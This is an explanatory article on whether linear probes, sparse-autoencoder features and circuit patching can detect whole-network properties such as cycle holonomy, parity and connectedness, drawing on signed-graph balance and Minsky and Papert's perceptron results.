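# Can probes and feature analysis detect global properties of a neural network's computation?

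## What do linear probes and feature analysis look at?

Interpretability is the study of what information a trained neural network holds at each stage of a computation and how that information leads to the output. Engineers choose how a network learns but not what it learns, so they have to measure what it learned after training. Two common methods, linear probes and feature analysis, do this piece by piece. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts one property from the network's internal values. Feature analysis breaks those values down into parts that a person can name.

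Some properties belong to a system as a whole rather than to any one part. For example, every exchange rate between two currencies can look ordinary, and a trader may still make a profit by changing dollars into euros, euros into yen, and yen back into dollars. Inspecting the rates one at a time would not reveal that profit. Whether probes and feature analysis would miss a comparable property in a neural network depends a lot on what they read.

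### A network as a graph

Probes and feature analysis work on a neural network's activations, which are the values the network computes as it turns an input into an output. It computes them in a series of layers. Each layer takes in a vector (a list of numbers), combines it with learned weights, usually applies a nonlinear function, and outputs a new vector. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations depend on the input.

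Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a vector of *d* numbers for each token position. Attention heads move information between positions, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the vector at each position separately. Neither kind of component overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, so the vector acts as a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step for layer $\ell$ as

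$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the total after the attention step. (They leave out a normalisation step, which for a fixed input does little more than rescale.) Unrolling this back to the first layer shows that $h_\ell$ equals the initial encoding of the input plus everything that the components up to layer $\ell$ have added.

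*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes the network as a graph whose nodes are components, with an edge from one component to another wherever the output of the first feeds the second. Every component adds to a shared total from which later components take their input, so a node has edges to nearly every node downstream, not just those in the next layer. A hundred components in strict sequence would have 4,950 edges. All edges point forward, from input to output, so the graph has no cycles.

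### Linear probes

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the probe as a way to see what the individual middle layers of a network contribute. A linear probe on layer $\ell$ has the form

$$\hat{y} = g(W h_\ell + b).$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activation vector, $W$ and $b$ are the probe's learned parameters, and $\hat{y}$ is its prediction of the property. The function $g$ turns raw scores into probabilities if the property is a category and leaves its input unchanged if it is a quantity.

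Suppose the property is whether a word is a noun or a verb. A researcher runs labelled sentences through the network without altering it, records $h_\ell$ at the position of each word, and fits $W$ and $b$ so that the probe's predictions match the labels. The score is the probe's accuracy on sentences not used for fitting. With only two categories, the probe needs just one direction $w$ in the *d*-dimensional space of activations. It takes a weighted sum of all *d* coordinates and compares the result with a threshold. Alain and Bengio found that such classifiers performed steadily better at deeper layers. They attributed this to training, which forces the last layer to make the classes linearly separable.

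Accuracy alone can mislead, because a probe with enough parameters may fit almost any labels. Barez and colleagues describe one remedy, a control task in which the researcher trains a second probe on randomly assigned labels. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity. If a probe scored 95% on real labels and 90% on random ones, its selectivity would be five percentage points, and the 95% would be weak evidence about the network.

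A good score with a good control shows that the property is *decodable* from the layer. It does not show that the network *uses* the property, since later layers may ignore it. Testing for use takes an intervention. In amnesic probing, the researcher deletes the part of the activation that lies along the probe's direction,

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\|w\|^2}\, w,$$

then lets the rest of the network run on $\tilde{h}$ and checks whether the output gets worse. If it does, the deleted information probably mattered, though the deletion may have damaged neighbouring information as well. If the output stays the same, little follows, because the network may hold a second copy elsewhere.

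### Features and sparse autoencoders

Researchers use feature analysis to try to find which properties a network represents, without having to choose a property in advance as they do with a probe. Single neurons are hard to use for this because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A leading explanation, still a hypothesis for large language models, is that networks store more concepts than they have dimensions by giving each concept a direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. A direction that stands for one concept is called a feature.

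The standard tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, give the decomposition as

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \varepsilon(x).$$

The $v_i$ are the feature directions, each of length one. The coefficients $f_i(x)$ give the strength of each feature on this input, and most of them are zero. The vector $b$ is a constant offset, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the part of the activation that the dictionary doesn't capture. In experiments on Pythia-70M, a small language model, the dictionary had 64 times as many features as the activation had dimensions, and the error term still accounted for 1–15% of the variance.

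An SAE learns its dictionary from a large collection of activations, without labels. Writing $\hat{x}$ for the reconstruction (everything on the right-hand side except the error) and $f$ for the list of coefficients, training minimises the average of

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1.$$

The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction. The other term penalises the total size of the coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features but worse reconstruction. The directions need a fixed length because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking every coefficient and stretching the directions to compensate, without making the coefficients any sparser.

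Training produces directions without labels, so researchers add the labels afterwards. They collect the passages on which a feature is most active and work out what those passages have in common, often with automated help. Marks and colleagues also label features by what the features cause the model to output. These labels are interpretations, and they can be wrong or too narrow even when the direction is useful.

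In a basic SAE, the encoder computes each feature $f_i(x)$ by taking a weighted sum of all the coordinates of $x$ and setting negative results to zero, so each feature works like a linear probe trained without labels. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites evaluations in which SAE features did not consistently beat simple linear baselines on probing tasks.

A basic SAE is also trained on activations from one place in the network, such as the output of one MLP or the residual stream at one layer. Newer variants called crosscoders use a single dictionary for several layers, but ordinary feature analysis describes activation vectors "in isolation", as Barez and colleagues put it. Researchers use a separate approach, circuit analysis, to study how the features at one place produce the features at another.

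### Circuits and patching

A circuit is a subgraph of the network to which researchers attribute a particular behaviour. Its nodes may be whole components or SAE features, and its edges are the connections through which they influence one another. To find a circuit, researchers measure how much each part matters to the behaviour, usually by patching.

In an example from Marks and colleagues, a language model reads "The teacher" and should continue with "is" rather than "are". The researcher measures this choice with a number $M$, the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". The researcher then runs the model on "The teachers" and records the activation of one component. Next, the researcher runs the model on "The teacher" again, replaces that component's activation with the recorded value, and lets the computation continue. If $M$ increases sharply, the component influences the choice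 of verb.

Patching an edge is more delicate. The researcher overwrites only what component *i* passes to component *j*, and every other recipient of *i*'s output gets the original value. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, the importance of the edge on input $x$ is

$$s_{ij}(x) = M(\text{original run}) - M(\text{run with edge } ij \text{ patched}).$$

A score far from zero means that the edge matters for this behaviour.

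Doing this for thousands of edges is slow. Edge attribution patching replaces the experiment with a first-order estimate: the change in the value that travels along the edge, multiplied by the gradient of $M$ with respect to that value,

$$s_{ij}(x) \approx \frac{\partial M}{\partial h_{ij}} \cdot \left(h_{ij}^{\text{clean}} - h_{ij}^{\text{corrupt}}\right),$$

where "clean" is the original input and "corrupt" the altered one. Two forward passes and one backward pass through the network give the estimate for every edge at once. The cost is that the estimate ignores curvature, so it can go wrong where the network responds nonlinearly or where several edges interact.

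Another method, Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC), runs the actual patching experiments. It starts at the output, works backwards, and removes each edge whose patching changes $M$ by less than a set threshold. Removed edges stay removed, so each decision depends on the earlier ones, and the final circuit can depend on the order in which ACDC visits the edges.

To score an edge, the researcher changes only that edge but measures $M$ at the end of the network, after everything downstream has responded. A table of these scores is piecemeal because each one is the effect of changing a single edge while the others respond as they normally would. Two edges that can compensate for each other may therefore both score close to zero, which is one of several limits on what circuits explain.

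### What "local" means

"Local" has at least four meanings when applied to these tools, and only some of those meanings imply that the tools must miss global properties.

In much of the literature, "local" refers to a region of the data. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, calls one older explanation method "strictly local" and says that SHAP, which estimates how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction, offers both local and global explanations. *A Gauge Theory of Superposition* (2026) sorts contexts into clusters and treats each cluster as having its own local feature space. *Can SAEs capture neural geometry*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes activations for temperature that lie along a curved shape. A feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" is active at one end and a different feature, about extreme heat, is active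 at the other, so each feature covers only a local part of the shape.

A tool that examines only a small region of the data can still combine connections. *Gauge-invariant representation holonomy* (2026) presents a method that takes a small loop of neighbouring inputs, calculates how the network's representation rotates from each input to the next, and multiplies those rotations around the loop to see whether they cancel out. The paper describes this measure as "inherently local" because it covers only the neighbourhood of the sampled loops, but it still combines rotations around a loop, as the currency trader does with exchange rates.

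A circuit is local in that it covers one subgraph and leaves out the rest of the network. A researcher who traces how the vectors change through the whole subgraph is combining edges, and could in principle detect a property of a loop, such as a disagreement between two routes, as long as both routes lie inside the subgraph. Only ranking the edges by score would not reveal it, because that considers each edge separately.

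In the narrowest sense, a tool is *edge-local* if it examines each edge separately and never combines edges around a loop. "Edge-local" is not an established term in interpretability. The nearest usage is probably "edgewise", which *Do Sheaf Neural Networks Use Holonomy?* (2026) applies to the maps that a sheaf neural network (a network that operates on graphs) learns for individual edges. The strict definition is useful because the exchange-rate argument applies directly to edge-local tools. Separate results for each edge don't necessarily determine what happens on a round trip.

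That leaves the meaning that fits probes, where "local" refers to one layer. The review that calls some methods strictly local also compares probes to thermometers inserted into the hidden layers. The comparison is fair in that a probe leaves the network as it was, but a thermometer takes one number at one spot, whereas a probe reads a whole vector. **A linear probe on a layer is therefore not edge-local in the strict sense.** For a probe with direction $w$ on the residual stream, the formula for the running total gives

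$$w^\top h_\ell = w^\top h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} w^\top\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ and $\mathrm{MLP}_k$ stand for what those components added at the position in question. Every component that has written to that position so far can contribute to the reading, and many of those contributions already depend on what still earlier components did. The same goes for an SAE feature in the residual stream.

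In the transformer described above, later layers receive information from earlier ones only through the residual stream, so the stream must contain every earlier result that still affects the output. But that information may be spread across many token positions, and a typical probe reads only one. A linear probe also computes only a weighted sum of the activations it reads. The trader's profit depends on the product of three rates, which a weighted sum of those rates does not in general reveal. A linear probe can still read the profit if an earlier layer has already multiplied the rates and written the result along some direction in the residual stream.

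## Where does a neural network have cycles?

A transformer's forward pass has no *directed* cycle, which is a closed path that follows every edge in its own direction, because every edge points from input to output. It does have many *undirected* cycles, which ignore the direction of the edges, since two different paths between the same two points are enough to create one. Directed cycles appear when a network's outputs return as its inputs. Researchers also draw graphs over groups of inputs or along paths through input space, and these can have cycles that the network's computation does not follow.

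In each case, we can carry something around the cycle and compare the result with the original. A mismatch is a fault only if the two were supposed to be equal.

A plain feedforward network, with no skip connections, has no cycles of either sort. Bosca and Ghrist (2026), in *Neural Networks as Local-to-Global Computations*, represent it as a single line of nodes. Each node holds an intermediate result, and each edge stands for one step of the computation. An edge is consistent if applying its step to the values at its start gives the values at its end. For a fixed input, the only values consistent on every edge are those the forward pass computes, so checking every edge is enough to check the whole computation in such a network.

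### Two paths between the same points

A skip connection is the simplest way to add a cycle. It adds a block's input $x$ to the block's output $f(x)$, where the block might be an MLP. The cycle is formed by two paths from $x$ to the sum, one through the block and one that carries $x$ around it unchanged. If $x = (1, 2)$ and the block outputs $(0.5, -1)$, the two paths carry different vectors, and their sum is $(1.5, 1)$.

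The two paths are meant to disagree. If they agreed on every input, the block would always output a copy of $x$, and the layer would only double it. *Curved Inference* (2025) describes the outputs of attention and MLP layers as "delta vectors", which are changes to the running total rather than competing versions of it.

These cycles are very common. Connecting $N$ nodes takes $N-1$ edges, and every additional edge adds one independent cycle. The hundred components in strict sequence described earlier have 4,950 edges, and therefore 4,950 − 99 = 4,851 independent cycles. Disagreement between parallel paths is not a sign of a fault, since it occurs in thousands of cycles in every large transformer.

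A more informative comparison is between two orders of doing the same kinds of step. Chang and Chang (2025), in *Inverse-Free Wilson Loops for Transformers*, lay out the residual stream as a grid of token positions and layers. Information at position $j$ in layer $\ell$ can reach position $i$ in layer $\ell+1$ by two routes. Attention can move it from $j$ to $i$ before the layer step at $i$, or the layer step can happen at $j$ before attention in the next layer moves it. They propose to follow a small random change $v$ along both routes and average the squared difference:

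$$\kappa^2 = \mathbb{E}_v \left\| T^{\text{layer}}_{i,\ell}\, T^{\text{attn}}_{i\leftarrow j,\ell}\, v \;-\; T^{\text{attn}}_{i\leftarrow j,\ell+1}\, T^{\text{layer}}_{j,\ell}\, v \right\|^2.$$

Each $T$ is the derivative of one step, which measures how a small change in that step's input changes its output. If the order makes no difference, $\kappa$ is zero. Chang and Chang hope that large values will predict unwanted sensitivity, such as a model changing its answer when someone reorders the documents in its prompt. But attention in neighbouring layers uses different weights, so we should expect some difference even in a healthy model. Their paper describes the test but reports no results, so we don't yet know how large $\kappa$ must be to cause concern.

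### Outputs that return as inputs

A feedback connection creates a directed cycle, where a mismatch can cause serious problems. *Sheaf Cohomology of Linear Predictive Coding Networks* (Seely, 2025) studies networks in which every edge predicts the activations at its far end. The network first adjusts its activations to minimize the total squared prediction error, then updates its weights.

Take two nodes, $h_1$ and $h_2$, that each hold a single number. The forward edge multiplies by 2, so $h_1 = 3$ predicts $h_2 = 6$. If the feedback edge multiplies by ½, it predicts $h_1 = 3$ and everything fits. If it multiplies by −½, it predicts $h_1 = -3$. Each edge is fine alone, but only zero satisfies both. In general, the comparison is between $h_1$ and $\Phi h_1$, where $\Phi$ is the feedback map applied after the forward map. Mathematicians call the combined map around a cycle its holonomy. (Seely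 uses a related term, monodromy.)

Seely tested the effect by training ten-layer linear networks, with feedback between adjacent layers, to reproduce their input. Each round trip rotated the activations by an angle $\theta$, from 0 (the loop reinforces itself) to $\pi$ (it contradicts itself completely). After 1,000 training steps, only networks with $\theta$ below 0.4 had reached an error of 0.001 or less. This cutoff depends on the learning rate, and networks with larger angles can converge at other rates.

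The reason is that each weight changes in proportion to the error on its edge times the activation feeding that edge. At $\theta = \pi$, the remaining error collected on edges next to nearly inactive nodes, so the weights that most needed to change hardly moved. This could not be detected from the size of the weights, because every weight matrix preserved length at the start of training. The successful and unsuccessful networks differed in how their forward and feedback weights combined.

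Looped transformers also have directed cycles, because they apply the same block of layers repeatedly to its own output before producing an answer. The network has a cycle if it is drawn as one block with an arrow from its output back to its input, but it is an ordinary forward graph if each pass is drawn as a separate copy of the block. The natural comparison is between the hidden state after one pass and the hidden state some passes later.

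Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers*, trained a looped transformer to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. It trained on strings of up to 21 bits and correctly classified every 40-bit test string. They gave it the alternating string 0101… and recorded the hidden state at the answer position after each pass through the loop. **States four passes apart were nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95**, where 1 means the same direction. When they sorted the states into four clusters, the model moved through the clusters in an almost fixed order after a brief initial period.

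The period of four may come from the input, since the parity of the ones so far in 0101… runs 0, 1, 1, 0 and then repeats. To check whether the clusters encoded parity, Kaissis and colleagues replaced the model's final readout with a table that assigned a parity to each cluster. The table gave the right answer for all held-out alternating strings, including strings longer than any in training, and for about 93% of the ordinary 40-bit test set. The hidden state does not return after a single pass, and this seems to be part of the computation, though the evidence comes from one small model on one task.

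It is less clear whether such motion is useful in larger looped models. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) treats oscillation as undesirable and considers reasoning complete when the state reaches a stable fixed point, where another pass leaves it unchanged. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) leaves open whether an orbit supports the computation or is a slowly fading by-product that delays settling. The answer may also depend on the layer. On school mathematics problems, *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that, for the same token, some layers within the repeated block often settled while others kept orbiting.

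An ordinary language model forms a directed cycle when it generates text, because each token it produces becomes part of its next input. Feeding whole answers back in creates a longer cycle. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked models to paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase the result, for 15 rounds. In their example from GPT-4o-mini, the wording about a US Senate rule changed from "serves as a safeguard" in round 7 to "acts as a protection" in round 8, then changed back in round 9.

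Each text was compared with the one two rounds earlier, on a scale where 1 means identical. In English, Llama-3-70B averaged 0.60 and Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.86. The pattern persisted when the prompt was changed or when different models were used from round to round. A reader could not detect this return to earlier wording from any single paraphrase. It is a fault only if the user wanted variety, since each paraphrase may be perfectly good.

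### Simulations of feedforward and feedback cycles

In *Directed Cycles as Higher-Order Units of Information Processing in Complex Networks*, Rajpal, Expert and Vasiliauskaitė (2025) simulated two kinds of four-node cycle that differ only in the direction of their edges. In the feedback cycle, all four edges point the same way around. The feedforward cycle has two parallel two-step paths from one node to another. They call both "directed", but following the arrows in the feedforward cycle never leads back to the starting node. It is a cycle only if edge direction is ignored, which is the kind found in a transformer.

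They placed one such cycle in a sparse random network, where each node's next value was a weighted sum of its inputs plus random noise, and compared it with a control in which two disconnected edges replaced the cycle. They ran 10,000 simulations per network and repeated the comparison across 1,000 networks. They measured transfer entropy, which is how much a source node's past helps predict a target node beyond what the target's own past predicts, and integrated information, which is how much better the cycle's joint state predicts its future than its parts do separately.

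Feedforward cycles transferred more information, while feedback cycles integrated more. As more of the network's edges pointed in a common direction, feedforward cycles aligned with that direction transferred less information and integrated almost none. Transfer and integration both rose in feedback cycles and in feedforward cycles that ran against that direction. The aligned feedforward cycle is the closest match to a skip connection, since all edges in a forward pass point forward.

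This is some evidence that cycles can act as units with their own properties, which their shape alone doesn't determine. It is weak evidence about language models because the simulated networks were linear and untrained. The measures also concern prediction over time, and a cycle could score highly on them without any contradiction around it.

### Cycles among contexts

The remaining cycles are in graphs that researchers build to describe a network. *A Gauge Theory of Superposition* gives each cluster of contexts its own feature space. It sorts about 200,000 activations from one layer of Llama 3.2 3B into 128 clusters, links neighbouring clusters, and uses activations near their shared boundary to fit a translation from one cluster's coordinates to the other's. The largest connected part of the graph has 90 clusters, 173 links and 84 independent cycles.

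Suppose three of the clusters contain prose, web text and code. The translations from prose to web text and from web text to code both match feature 1 with feature 1, but the translation from code back to prose matches feature 1 with feature 2. Applying all three in turn therefore takes feature 1 in prose to feature 2 in prose, so no single labelling of the features can agree with all three translations, although each may look reasonable by itself.

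The network never goes from prose to web text to code and back, so this example doesn't show an error in the network. Any fault lies in the assumption that one dictionary of features can serve every context, and perhaps also in the translations. The paper scores each translation against a reference computed from the clusters' own coordinate axes, so a mismatch is always relative to that reference. The cycles also depend on the researcher's choices. The paper's strictest filter on poorly determined translations left only 17 of the 84 cycles.

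### Closed paths through input space

Changing an input step by step until it returns to its original value also creates a cycle. *Gauge-invariant representation holonomy*, whose method multiplies rotations around a loop of inputs, gives the example of moving a handwritten digit's image around a small four-step loop. Shifting it right, down, left and up by the same amount would restore the original image.

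A deterministic network has the same activations again when its input returns to its starting value, so the method compares orientations at the start and end rather than activations. It finds each rotation by aligning the activations of similar inputs around one point with those around the next.

The paper interprets any rotation left over after the whole loop as curvature in the network's representation, not as an error. A purely linear network should have no leftover rotation, while a nonlinear network may need some to perform its task. In the digit example, the leftover rotation was about a thousand times larger in a network whose features distort when the image shifts than in one whose features mostly shift with the image. This ratio may be unreliable because most values in the paper are close to the method's numerical noise.

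### Whole-system properties that need no cycle

Some properties of the whole network, such as connectedness, don't depend on any cycle. If ten components form a chain, cutting the middle link splits it into two pieces, although there was no cycle before or after the cut. Topologists count pieces and cycles separately, with numbers that *Sheaf theory* (2025) describes as measuring connected components, holes and so on. Both counts can change while the number of edges stays the same. Four nodes and three edges can form a line, with one piece and no cycle, or a triangle and a separate node, with two pieces and one cycle.

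Many small parts can also have a large total effect without a cycle. Suppose 1,000 components each raise a model's score for some answer by 0.01, and their effects add. A researcher who ignores every effect below 0.05 will miss their total effect of 10. The threshold causes this error, and adding up the measurements would fix it.

Effects can also cancel. Kaissis and colleagues split a training example's influence on a looped model's prediction into one contribution per pass, and these contributions add up exactly to the usual single score. An example that helps in early passes and hurts in later ones can therefore have a total near zero, which hides both effects. The order of the contributions doesn't affect their sum, whereas the order of the maps around a cycle can change the result.

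## Why can a check of every connection miss a property of a cycle?

In a triangle of nodes A, B and C, each node records yes-or-no answers as +1 and −1, but the nodes may differ in which number stands for yes. Each edge has a sign for translating between its two nodes. A sign of +1 means they use the same code, and −1 means they use opposite codes. Multiplying A's answer by the three signs in turn translates it from A to B to C and back to A. If the product of the signs is +1, the answer comes back unchanged, but if the product is −1, a yes comes back as a no, so the three translations cannot all be right.

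As with the currency trader's profit, inspecting the edges one at a time may reveal nothing about the product.

### The eight cases

Three edges with two possible signs each give eight triangles.

| AB | BC | CA | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | +1 |
| + | − | − | +1 |
| − | + | − | +1 |
| − | − | + | +1 |
| + | + | − | −1 |
| + | − | + | −1 |
| − | + | + | −1 |
| − | − | − | −1 |

AB is positive in two of the four rows with product +1 and in two of the four rows with product −1. The same is true of BC and CA. If all eight triangles are equally common, a guess at the product based on the sign of one edge will be right half the time, the same as chance. Knowing the signs of two edges doesn't help either. Within each group of four rows, AB and BC take each of their four combinations exactly once, so the product still depends on the sign of CA.

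We could instead give every edge its own score and add the scores up:

$$S = f_1(s_{AB}) + f_2(s_{BC}) + f_3(s_{CA}).$$

No choice of the functions $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ lets a threshold on $S$ separate the rows with product +1 from the rows with product −1. AB is positive in half of the rows in each group, so its average contribution to $S$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}\left(f_1(+1) + f_1(-1)\right)$ in both. The other two edges also contribute equally to both groups, so $S$ has the same average in each. If a threshold separated the groups, every score in one would be higher than every score in the other, and the averages would differ. The same argument covers scores that add a term for each pair of edges, because each pair also has the same distribution in both groups.

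An additive rule can beat chance even though the averages are equal. For example, the rule that predicts −1 when at least two edges are positive, and +1 otherwise, is wrong only for the all-positive and all-negative triangles, so it gets 6 of 8 right. No additive rule does better. Among the four triangles in which AB is positive, BC and CA match in two and differ in the other two. An additive score has the same average over the first two triangles as over the other two, so any threshold misclassifies at least one of the four. The same is true of the four triangles in which AB is negative, so every additive rule makes at least two mistakes.

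All of this assumes that the eight triangles are equally common. If each edge were independently positive 90% of the time, always guessing +1 would be right 75.6% of the time, and guessing the sign of AB would be right 82% of the time. An additive rule that predicts +1 only when all three edges are positive would be right 97.3% of the time, failing on triangles with exactly two negative edges. A linear rule can therefore score very well on unbalanced data without computing the product.

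### Longer cycles, parity and connectedness

In a cycle of *n* edges, any *n* − 1 of the signs take all their combinations equally often whether the product is +1 or −1. A score that adds up terms has the same average in both classes unless at least one term depends on all *n* edges. Linear rules also get worse as the cycle grows. The best one compares the number of negative edges with a cutoff, and its accuracy is

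$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2^n}\binom{n-1}{\lfloor (n-1)/2 \rfloor}.$$

That is 75% for three edges, 62.3% for ten and about 54% for a hundred.

This property is called parity, since the product depends only on whether the number of negative edges is odd or even. Minsky and Papert proved the classic result about it in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (1967) and developed the theory at length in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). They asked which properties of a whole picture a perceptron could recognise from tests on small parts of it. The perceptron was an early pattern-recognition machine that runs many such tests, adds up the weighted results and compares the total with a threshold.

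They first limited the diameter of the region each test could cover, but found it more revealing to limit the number of points. They defined the *order* of a property as the smallest *k* for which some weighted sum of tests, each depending on at most *k* points, decides the property. Whether a picture has more than ten black points has order 1, since the machine only has to count them. Whether two points differ in colour has order 2. The parity of *n* points has order *n*, so at least one single test must depend on all *n* points.

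Their proof uses the fact that parity doesn't depend on *which* points are black. Suppose that a weighted sum of tests on at most *k* points decides parity. If we average this sum over every rearrangement of the points, the average must still decide parity. The average depends only on the number *t* of black points, and it is a polynomial in *t* of degree at most *k*. It has to change sign every time *t* goes up by one, so it changes sign *n* times as *t* goes from 0 to *n*. A polynomial of degree at most *k* can change sign at most *k* times, so *k* must be at least *n*.

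Even with tests on every group of points, the weights become a problem. For the triangle, let $x_i$ be 1 if edge *i* is negative and 0 if it is positive. The expression

$$x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2(x_1x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_3) + 4x_1x_2x_3$$

equals 1 when the number of negative edges is odd and 0 when it is even. The weights double in size with each additional point in a test. *reading perceptron book*, a set of notes on the 1969 volume, gives the general version: after averaging over rearrangements, a test on *M* + 1 points needs a weight of at least $2^M$ if the totals for odd and even inputs are to stay one unit apart. Minsky and Papert concluded that storing the weights would take more memory than storing a list of all the patterns. The difficulty comes partly from coding the edges as 0 and 1, since with signs of +1 and −1 the product is a single term with a weight of 1. That term still has to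 depend on every edge.

Tests of any fixed size also can't detect connectedness, which doesn't require a cycle. In a grid where every other row is completely black, the picture is connected only if each row in between has at least one black square joining the rows on either side. A perceptron that recognised connectedness could therefore tell whether each of many boxes contains a point, and Minsky and Papert proved that the order of that problem grows with the number of boxes. According to *reading perceptron book*, the order of connectedness grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of squares in the picture.

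The Euler number, which is the number of pieces minus the number of holes, is the one exception among properties that depend only on a picture's topology. It has order 4, because it equals the number of black squares, minus the number of adjacent black pairs, plus the number of two-by-two black blocks. The equivalent for a graph is the number of nodes minus the number of edges, which equals the number of pieces minus the number of independent cycles. In both earlier examples, the line of four nodes and the triangle with a separate node, this is 4 − 3 = 1. Local counts therefore give the difference between the number of pieces and the number of cycles, but not either number by itself.

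These results apply to machines that compute a single weighted sum and apply a threshold, not to step-by-step programs. Minsky and Papert showed that a small program can test whether a picture is connected by tracing its boundaries, using very little memory. The parity result also doesn't apply to two layers of thresholds. For the triangle, three units could test respectively whether at least one, at least two, and all three edges are negative. The first result minus the second plus the third is 1 exactly when the number of negative edges is odd. The 1969 theorems still limit what a linear readout can recover from the raw edge signs if no earlier step has combined them, but they don't limit what modern networks can compute, because those networks have many layers.

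### Relabelling the nodes

The codes in the triangle were arbitrary, so we can change them. Suppose the signs on AB, BC and CA are (+, +, −), and we swap the meanings of +1 and −1 at node C. Both edges that touch C change sign, which gives (+, −, +) and moves the negative sign from CA to BC. Swapping the code at B as well gives (−, +, +), which moves it to AB. These swaps can move the negative sign to any edge but can't remove it, because a cycle that passes through a node uses exactly two of that node's edges, and changing two signs leaves the product the same.

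So no particular edge is at fault. If CA seems to be the problem, we can choose codes that make CA positive, but then another edge will seem to be the problem. The freedom to choose codes is also a reason to treat the eight triangles as equally common. If a fair coin decides the code at each node, the four sign patterns with a given product come up equally often, and the individual signs reflect only the coin tosses.

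Graph theorists call this operation switching. Frank Harary had invented signed graphs by 1953 to treat a question in social psychology, according to *Matrices in the Theory of Signed Simple Graphs* (Zaslavsky, 2013). In that setting, the nodes are people and the signs can stand for liking and disliking. A signed graph is balanced if the product of the signs around every cycle is +1. In *On the notion of balance of a signed graph* (1954), Harary proved that a graph is balanced exactly when its nodes can be divided into two groups (one of which may be empty) so that every positive edge stays inside a group and every negative edge runs between the groups. In the coding example, each group contains the nodes that use the same code.

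Dénes König had proved an equivalent result years earlier, but he worked with a marked set of edges rather than signs that multiply. Zaslavsky regards the multiplication as the crucial step, and he uses switching to prove the theorem in a few lines. The proof starts from a spanning tree, a set of edges that connects all the nodes without forming a cycle. Working outwards from any node, we can switch codes until every edge in the tree is positive. Each remaining edge closes exactly one cycle with the tree, and its sign now equals the product of the signs around that cycle. The graph is balanced if no negative edges remain.

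### Transport and holonomy

A node in a neural network usually holds a vector rather than a yes or a no, so the translation along an edge has to be a matrix. The matrix $T_{vu}$ that carries a description at node *u* into the coordinates of node *v* is called the edge's *transport*. If we choose new coordinates at every node, with $U_v$ converting the old coordinates at *v* into the new ones, the transports become

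$$T'_{vu} = U_v\, T_{vu}\, U_u^{-1}.$$

This is a change of local coordinates, or *gauge change*, a term from physics. It changes how we write the descriptions, but not what they describe.

A cycle's holonomy is then the product of its transports in order. For the triangle, starting and ending at A,

$$h = T_{AC}\, T_{CB}\, T_{BA}.$$

The rightmost matrix acts first. Under a gauge change, the conversions at B and C cancel, which leaves $h' = U_A\, h\, U_A^{-1}$. So whatever coordinates we choose, $h'$ is the identity (the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged) exactly when $h$ is. The signed triangle is the special case in which every transport is a 1×1 matrix, and switching is its gauge change.

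To see how the relabelling works, suppose each node holds a two-dimensional vector, and the transports rotate it by 20° from A to B, 30° from B to C and 40° from C back to A, so the holonomy is a 90° rotation. If we turn the coordinates at B so that the first transport becomes 0°, the transport from B to C rises to 50°. If we then turn the coordinates at C so that this transport also becomes 0°, the transport from C to A rises to 90°. Two of the three edges now look trivial, and the transport on the third equals the whole holonomy.

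*A Gauge Theory of Superposition* proves the general version for transports that are rotations or reflections. For any spanning tree, we can choose coordinates that make the transport on every tree edge the identity. Each remaining edge then carries the holonomy of the cycle it closes. The paper's graph has 90 context clusters and 173 edges, so a spanning tree uses 89 edges. Whatever the model had learned, we could choose coordinates that make all 89 look perfect, and everything that coordinates cannot remove would then be on the other 84.

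A *global frame* is a choice of coordinates in which every transport is the identity. The same paper proves that a connected graph has no global frame if any of its cycles has a holonomy other than the identity, because in a global frame the product of the transports around every cycle would be the identity. Conversely, if every cycle's holonomy is the identity, then choosing coordinates that make every transport on the spanning tree the identity also makes the remaining transports the identity. A graph without cycles, such as a plain feedforward chain, therefore always has a global frame.

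*Semantic Sections* (2026) uses the term *twisted section* for a candidate meaning that matches across every edge but comes back changed after a full loop. Two examples are a yes at A in a triangle with product −1 and feature 1 in the earlier case of prose, web text and code.

### When adding the edges is enough

Some properties of a cycle are sums, and additive scores can compute them exactly. Suppose A, B and C are points on a hillside, and the measured height differences are +3 metres from A to B, +2 from B to C and −4 from C to A. A walk around the triangle ends at the height where it began, so the differences should add up to zero. They add up to 1 metre, so at least one measurement is wrong. A linear readout that gives each edge a weight of 1 computes this total for any three values.

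Changing the local coordinates doesn't affect the total around the triangle. If we raise the zero level at B by 10 metres, the difference from A to B falls by 10 metres and the difference from B to C rises by the same amount. The edges do need to share units. If one difference were in feet, we would have to give it a different weight in the readout, and if the units varied unpredictably from one triangle to the next, no fixed set of weights would work.

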